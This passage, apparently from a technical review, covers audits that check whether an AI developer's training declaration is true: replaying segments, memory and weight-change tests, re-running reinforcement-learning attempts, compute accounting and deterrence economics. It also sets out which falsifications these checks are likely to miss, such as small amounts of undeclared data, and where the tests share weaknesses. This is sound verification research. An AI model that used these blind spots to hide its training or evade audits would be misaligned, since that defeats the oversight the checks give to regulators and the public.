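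seed = (contributor's address × training step) + number of earlier submissions for that step

The seed determined which prompts the contributor had to use, and a validator could repeat the selection. In that run, the organization updating the weights was trusted and the contributors were not. When the developer is under suspicion, an outside verifier has to hold the commitments and run the checks.

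Graders need as much attention as prompts, because a grader that rewards working cyber-exploits could teach a model to write them even if the prompts look like ordinary programming exercises. The verifier needs the exact grader to check a score. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that developers who release such agents typically don't include a reward that others can run. If the grader is a language model, the commitment should cover its weights and instructions, and probably its training history.

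Other models can influence training even more directly. Lambert describes recent methods in which developers train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine their abilities in a final "student" model. The student learns from the specialists' assessments of its own attempts. Data used to train a specialist can therefore affect the student without appearing in the student's prompts or attempts, so a complete declaration must also cover the specialists' training.

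Some attempts also depend on things outside the developer's control. Lambert shows measurements from Microsoft AI in which a typical attempt at web research lasted 51 minutes and took 89 turns. A website may change before a verifier repeats the attempt, so the developer has to record what the model received from it. Cursor can release an improved checkpoint to its customers several times a day, and it uses their real interactions as rewards. A verifier can't regenerate those interactions. A timely hash would prevent the developer from changing the records later, but only tracing could show that the customers were real.

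Developers also discard many attempts, for example because a problem was too easy to teach the model anything. A developer could declare a favourable selection as if it were every attempt the model produced. The developer should therefore commit to the rule for discarding attempts and record the discarded ones too. If the seeds fix how many attempts each prompt should have, the verifier can count them and notice any that are missing.

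### Re-running the attempts

A developer could falsely declare that its model wrote an attempt that came from a person or another model. The hash, the score and the weight update could all still be correct, so the verifier has to run the model again to find the false statement.

Checking an attempt takes less time than generating it because a model generates text one token at a time, while a verifier who has the finished text can process all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast, and Jaghouar and colleagues report checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

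In the INTELLECT-2 run, the contributor's software committed to some of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator recomputed the values and compared them, allowing for small differences between chips. This could reveal a contributor who had used the wrong model or a compressed copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a related system that stores a 4-byte summary for each token and checks that the attempt came from the right checkpoint.

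Karvonen and colleagues explain that matching internal values show that a text is consistent with a calculation by the model, but not that the model generated it, because feeding somebody else's text through the model would produce the same values. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added statistical checks. Tokens generated by a smaller model would often have low probabilities under the declared model, so the validator looked for an unusual number of low-probability tokens. It also checked that each attempt had either reached the maximum length or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

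Karvonen and colleagues use the random seed for a stricter test. At each position, a language model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. A common way to choose between them is to add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and take the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the noise. If v is the token the verifier would have chosen and c is the one in the declared attempt, the discrepancy is:

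δ = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

The discrepancy between the two tokens is zero when they are the same, and it grows as the declared token becomes harder to explain by rounding differences. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the average discrepancy distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999.

Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. For Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from honest variation. Even a 98% match leaves some uncertainty over a long attempt. Attempts in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so an honest one could differ from the verifier's copy in up to about 200 places.

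The same test could verify the origin of synthetic data that a developer generated before training, if the developer kept the prompts and seeds. The verifier would also need the model that generated the data. If another company owns that model, that company would probably have to run the test.

### Exact re-runs

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the remaining uncertainty is avoidable. The calculations that language models use to produce text usually give exactly the same result every time if the conditions are the same. The developer has to record:

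- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how it divided the model between chips;
- the versions of the software;
- the number of sequences that the chips processed together at each step.

Only the last of these changes during normal operation, and it is a single whole number per step. The content of the other sequences made no difference in any of the tests. The verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the text as well as the calculations.

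Repeated runs differed only for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an uncontrolled order. One was the large open model Kimi-K2-Thinking. For the small model Qwen3 8B, choosing a different version of that software removed the differences.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B. For one of the two main kinds of calculation in each layer, the results matched those of four GPU types exactly. For the other, attention, all 71 million numbers compared in a 4,000-token test matched. With exact matches, the verifier can fail a sampled attempt for one wrong token.

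Cankaya estimates the computation needed to re-run 3,200 random texts averaging 6,000 tokens, the same number of checks as in the data-centre gateway proposal. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the basic arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply that by at least ten. With this imitation included, attempts of 10,000 tokens would need roughly 50 processors. Lambert thinks that the hour-long attempts in some current training probably contain millions of tokens, and at a million tokens each they would need several thousand processors. A verifier with the right GPUs would not need to imitate the rounding.

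The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other manufacturers, although several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya repeated runs on GPUs. It also covers only text generation, not the calculation of gradients. An exact re-run can show that the declared model wrote an attempt, but the verifier still has to replay the weight update to confirm that the developer trained on that attempt.

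Re-running an attempt also requires the weights that produced it, which change constantly in reinforcement learning. The servers that distributed weights in the INTELLECT-2 run kept only the last five versions. Morrison and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 runs replaced the weights while attempts were in progress, so one attempt could contain text from more than one version. To make such a run checkable, the developer would have to record which weights produced each part of an attempt and be able to recover every version.

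## Running the checks together and judging the result

Each of these checks covers only part of a declaration, so a verifier has to decide what order to run them in and what to conclude from the results. Choi and colleagues propose an audit that runs tests needing little compute on every segment and replays only a small number of segments. Later tools improve several steps of this audit without changing the overall plan.

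### The audit from start to finish

Before the audit begins, the developer publishes the roots of its dataset and its checkpoints, so it can no longer change either unnoticed. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is identical to the model in question.
2. Compute the seed from the dataset's hashes, then use it to work out the data order and the held-out examples.
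3. Compare the first checkpoint with the starting weights that the seed requires. The generator gives the same weights every time, so a mismatch is enough to reject the transcript.
4. Run four tests on every segment: the order test, the omission bound, a check that the average held-out loss changes smoothly, and a check that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
5. Put any segment that fails a test in a queue for replay.
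6. Add segments chosen at random.
7. Replay the whole queue and compare the results with the reported checkpoints.
8. Accept the transcript if everything passes, and investigate if anything fails.

A sudden change in the held-out loss suggests that the checkpoints on either side did not come from one continuous run.

Replaying random segments is meant to catch undeclared data that went into every segment, which the weight-change test misses. Suppose honest training would move the weights by 10 units in each segment, and the undeclared data raises this to 12. The weights then move by 12 in every segment, so none looks unusual, but replaying any one of them with the declared data would give about 10.

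In the replays, the verifier can now compare gradients as well as weights. This adds little time because a sample of the gradient values is enough. *OVIG* reports that using 200,000 of 24.9 million gradient values cut the statistical comparison from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds per update, with almost the same limits.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a replay queue for the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. The checkpoints include everything needed to resume training, such as the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators and the position in the dataset. The queue contained ten targets, one of them drawn at random after the trainer had sealed the records. Seven targets passed, and the verifier stopped when the eighth failed, so it never reached the random target. By then it had replayed 34 training steps, because it repeated some stretches and also checked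 preceding steps. A compute budget should therefore be based on how much training the verifier repeats, not on the number of targets. Stopping at the first failure saves computation when one failure is enough to reject a run, but it does not show how much of the record is wrong.

### What an audit costing 5% would catch

Let α be the share of data that the verifier samples, m the number of equal segments and Q the number it replays. As a fraction of the original training computation, the audit costs:

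cost = 4 × α × ⅓ + Q / m

The 4 stands for four loss measurements per segment. Two use the segment's own data, before and after training on it, one uses held-out data, and one uses a sample from the whole run. If the verifier uses the same held-out data and whole-run sample throughout, each needs only one new measurement per checkpoint. The ⅓ is the compute needed to measure a loss, as a fraction of the compute needed to train on the same text.

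With 1% samples, the memory tests use about 1.3% of the training run's compute. For a run of 1,000 segments, replaying 10 flagged segments and 29 random ones adds 3.9%, for a total of about 5.2%. If the run's compute cost $100 million, the audit would cost about $5.2 million. Hashing adds very little, but storing the checkpoints and repeating segments to set the tolerance would cost extra.

The table shows what the checks would probably catch on this budget. The percentages cover only the 29 random replays and are calculated on the assumption that a replay always exposes the undeclared data.

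| What the declaration misstates | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The starting weights came from a trained model | The seed check rejects the transcript |
| The developer skipped half of a segment's data | The omission bound flags the segment, and replay confirms the problem |
| The transcript joins two different runs | The weight change and memory tests flag the switch |
| Undeclared data went into every segment | Any replay can reveal it |
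| Undeclared data went into 100 segments | 95% chance of detection |
| Undeclared data went into 10 segments | 25% chance, or more if the weight changes stand out |
| Undeclared data went into one segment | 3% chance, or more if the weight change stands out |
| A few hundred undeclared documents went in | Detection is unlikely |
| The data are of a different kind than declared | No detection without inspecting the data |

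Doubling the random replays to 58 would bring the compute overhead to about 8.1% and raise the 25% chance to 44%. Step records like those proposed in *Training Witnesses* would help more when the undeclared data are concentrated in a few segments, because the records cover every update.

### Matching the checks to the claims

No single check supports every claim a developer might make. In this table, "partly" means that a pass supports the claim only in some cases or together with another check. The "amount" column shows whether a check helps establish a minimum, a maximum or both.

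| Check | Used | Not used | Nothing else used | Amount | Kind | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset commitment | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | The root and selected items or hashes |
| Seed check | No | No | Partly | No | No | Dataset hashes and the first checkpoint |
| Memory tests | Yes, for groups of examples | No | No | Minimum | No | Samples of the data and all checkpoints |
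| Weight-change test | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | All checkpoints |
| Segment replay | Partly | Partly | Partly | Both, partly | No | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable chips |
| Step records | Yes | Exact text only | Partly | Both | No | A recording program running during training |
| Tests on the finished model | Partly | Can contradict the claim | No | No | No | The model's replies or probabilities |
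| Inspection of the data | No | Partly | No | No | Yes, for declared data | Readable data |
| Compute accounting | No | No | Partly | Maximum | No | Measurements from all the developer's chips |

The checks cannot confirm without qualification that the developer used only the declared data. Testing that claim requires the seed check to rule out a trained starting model, replay or step records to look for data added during the run, and compute accounting to look for other runs. Claims that the developer excluded a restricted subject or a particular novel also depend on that claim.

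For reinforcement learning, the verifier also has to re-run some of the model's attempts.

### False alarms

Four tests on 1,000 segments give 4,000 results. If each test wrongly flags 1% of honest segments, an honest developer will get about 40 flags. Lowering that rate to about 0.25% would cut the number to about ten. Choi and colleagues leave the choice of some thresholds to future work. A verifier could instead replay the ten most unusual segments, whatever their scores.

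A false declaration can also pass some tests by chance. If the declared order is unrelated to the real one, about ten of 1,000 segments will still pass an order test at the 1% level. The verifier should therefore combine the results from all segments before deciding that the order is genuine.

Replay has false alarms of its own. *OVIG* gives a formula for an honest run with K intervals, of which R would wrongly fail. If the verifier replays q of them at random, the chance of at least one failure is:

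1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q)

At the worst rate in the paper's tests, 11 of 1,000 honest intervals would fail. Replaying 29 of those 1,000 would produce at least one failure 28% of the time.

Such a failure would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose one developer in 20 puts undeclared data into a tenth of its segments and the others are honest. With the same limits, the audit would produce a failed replay for 95% of the dishonest developers and 28% of the honest ones, so only about 15% of the developers with a failure would be dishonest. If the false-alarm rate for a whole audit were 0.5%, the figure *OVIG* uses in its payment calculations, that share would be 91%.

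Repeating a failed replay removes false alarms caused by random noise. But if the tolerance is wrong for this kind of run, an honest segment could fail every time, so the verifier should also recalibrate the tolerance on that segment.

### Checks with the same weakness

If two independent tests each miss a false statement 10% of the time, they both miss it only 1% of the time. The order test, the omission bound and the heatmap aren't independent, because they all depend on the model's memory of recent data, which is weak when the learning rate is low. Near the end of training they may all miss the same false statement, so passing all three there is little more evidence than passing one.

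The weight-change test, like ordinary replay, measures distances between sets of weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot detect harmful changes that move the weights only slightly. Comparing gradients would add more in this case than another memory test.

Replay helps when the declared settings are false. If a transcript misstates the learning rate, the weight change may look normal even though the segment contained extra data. Replaying the segment with the declared learning rate should produce a different checkpoint from the reported one.

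Good benchmark scores add almost no evidence that the declared data was used. In one *OVIG* experiment, targeted changes to the training updates altered all ten chosen predictions of an image classifier but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Evidence from people has different weaknesses. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might notice a false declaration. The verifier could interview engineers and ask them to compare the relevant part of the declaration with what they know of the run. Engineers can lie, and a developer can limit what each of them knows, but neither problem depends on the learning rate or hardware noise.

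### From a flag to a finding

A flag means that a segment looks unusual. The cause may be chance or a legitimate change in the data, so a flag should trigger only a replay.

A failed replay is more serious. If repeated replays confirm it, the declared data, code and settings almost certainly did not produce the reported checkpoint on working hardware. The cause could still be a clerical error in the batch order, a different software version or a chip fault. If training is exactly repeatable and the developer kept step records, the verifier can compare the replay with them to find the first update where they differ, which narrows the search to a single batch.

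To prove the declaration is false, the verifier has to rule out these explanations or find evidence of what really happened. A corrected declaration can provide that evidence if replay fails with the original data but succeeds with the corrected data. A memory test could also provide it by matching a different dataset, as happened with the mislabelled Pythia model. That result showed the documentation was almost certainly wrong, but it did not show that anyone had lied.

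Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings in international agreements, and most would also suit a company audit. The verifier first asks for an explanation. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts for this, so that the parties can settle misunderstandings before they lead to accusations.

If the explanation is not convincing, the verifier can investigate more closely, for example by replaying more segments or interviewing more staff. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they repeat the inventory of a whole facility after an unclear result. A closer investigation takes time and money, which gives the operator a reason to keep careful records.

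The next step is to reveal more information. An automated test that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" could give details, and people could read the code or data. Baker and colleagues would have the developer's own employees read it first, and the verifier's staff only if necessary.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. That would stop any ongoing violation in those clusters, but it could be very expensive for an innocent developer. Partial penalties are another option, mainly to deter a developer from splitting a large violation into many small ones that each look ambiguous.

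### Accounting for the rest of the computation

Even a perfect replay tests only the run the developer declared. *Compute accounting* means checking that declared work adds up to the total computation the developer's chips performed. If it does, there is little room for a large hidden run.

Compute accounting also limits how much computation a developer can use to produce a false transcript. Choi and colleagues wanted their audit to withstand a developer willing to use far more computation on a false transcript than on the original training. Baker and colleagues note that compute accounting may let the verifier assume the developer had no more computation for this than the declared run would take. The developer then could not produce a false transcript that requires more computation than honest training.

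They describe three ways to do the accounting. The simplest uses the number of hours that the chips were active:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 50% utilization, which large training runs commonly reach, the run would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest developer that achieved only 40% would have used 6.9 million, and about 20% of its chip-hours would look unexplained to a verifier who assumed 50%.

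The verifier can't just assume a low utilization, because a developer more efficient than assumed would have spare hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps charge for this technical help, since it would lower their costs.

The second approach estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. Energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the clock speed, so the estimate requires detailed measurements. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the measured computation would then look undeclared. A rule could limit this repetition, but banning it would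 make training much less efficient.

The third approach compares power use or network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. It is unclear how reliably this identifies the work, since a shorter computation might produce the same pattern.

All three approaches depend on the declared work being real. A developer could overstate the amount of work by listing the same work twice or by counting calculations that the program never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicate entries, checking the code for unnecessary calculations and requiring the developer to reproduce intermediate results.

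*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives compute accounting a medium feasibility rating and an estimated development time of less than a year. Ansari (2026) is more cautious about the measurements in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Classifiers have recognized AI training from data-centre measurements with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when operators cooperated. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Until then, regulators rely on figures that developers report.

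Even good accounting leaves a margin of error, and a 10% margin on a run of 10²⁵ operations could hide a separate run of 10²⁴. Small additions to the declared run are much harder to notice. In the GPT-2 experiment, adding 5% more data to one of 18 segments raised the total computation by only about 0.3%. Compute accounting also has to cover every cluster the developer can use. Cankaya and colleagues designed a data-centre gateway that would provide evidence about a known cluster, but they leave the search for hidden clusters to other methods.

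### Other constraints on the transcript

Researchers later found that early proof-of-learning checks accepted some false records. Choi and colleagues report that the seed rule, the memory tests, replay and the weight-change test together catch every type of false record published by 2023.

Baker and colleagues list further constraints that a verifier could add:

- The replay must reproduce the optimizer's state and intermediate results, as well as the weights.
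- The replay must match values that a chip or a network device logged independently during training.
- The developer must produce certain values within a set time, or make them depend on a number that the verifier supplies during the run. This shows that the developer did not calculate them earlier.
- The performance of the checkpoints must follow *scaling laws*, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation used to train it.
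- The gradients from different batches must not be unusually similar, because that would suggest that the data did not shape the training in the normal way.
- Changing part of the run, such as the data or the weights, must have the expected effect.

Scaling laws are among the less precise of these constraints and may not hold for a new kind of model, so a departure from them should lead to a replay, not a rejection. Records from a network device are more useful than scaling laws because they come from outside the developer's machines. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough to rule out every false transcript.

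### Can a verifier rely on tests without a security proof?

These tests are *heuristic*. They have caught the false records that researchers tried, but nobody has proved that they would catch all others. The chance that a false transcript passes the combined audit (δ₂ in the formal definition given earlier) is unknown.

One argument for using them anyway is that an audit can deter lying without catching every lie. *OVIG* expresses this as a condition under which honesty pays better:

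(p − η) × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance of detecting a lie and η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest developer. R is the reward for passing, L the penalty for failing, S the training cost that the developer saves by lying, and V the extra value of an undetected lie. If lying saves no training cost but is worth an extra $1 billion when undetected, p is 95%, and η is 0.5%, then R and L together must exceed about $53 million. That is a realistic sum for a company that could lose access to a large market.

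The tests also fit the way developers already train models, whereas the alternatives with stronger guarantees are far from ready. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that recent work is beginning to formalize and prototype zero-knowledge proofs of training. A verifier who waited for such proofs would have to accept declarations on trust for years. Baker and colleagues think that the prescribed starting weights and data order, together with the memory tests, might also expose some kinds of misleading training code, although Choi and colleagues did not design them for that.

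The main objection is that a developer can study the published tests before deciding whether to lie. Catching known kinds of false records is therefore weak evidence that the tests would catch a new kind, and the history of proof-of-learning shows that new kinds appear. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and expect others to look for weaknesses. Their experiments used models with at most 1 billion weights. The newer limits in *OVIG* are also empirical, and the paper warns that they may not hold after large changes to the model, software or hardware.

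A formal proof holds only if its assumptions do. *Training Witnesses* proves a limit on the chance that a chain with a given number of false updates will pass, but only if the developer cannot forge the recording program's output. The verifier can use such a proof to identify which assumption to test.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that all verification tools are imperfect, but that combining them can make up for their individual weaknesses. They still think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

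The missing proof matters more when the developer has more to gain. In the example above, if the real chance of detection were 25% instead of 95%, the reward and penalty would have to total about $3 billion instead of $53 million. A verifier can calculate the chance of detection for kinds of false declaration that researchers have studied, but not for kinds that nobody has thought of yet. For a company with a modest amount to gain, a heavy penalty can make up for that uncertainty. A sufficient penalty is much harder to find for a government hiding a military programme, so a treaty would need evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own records.
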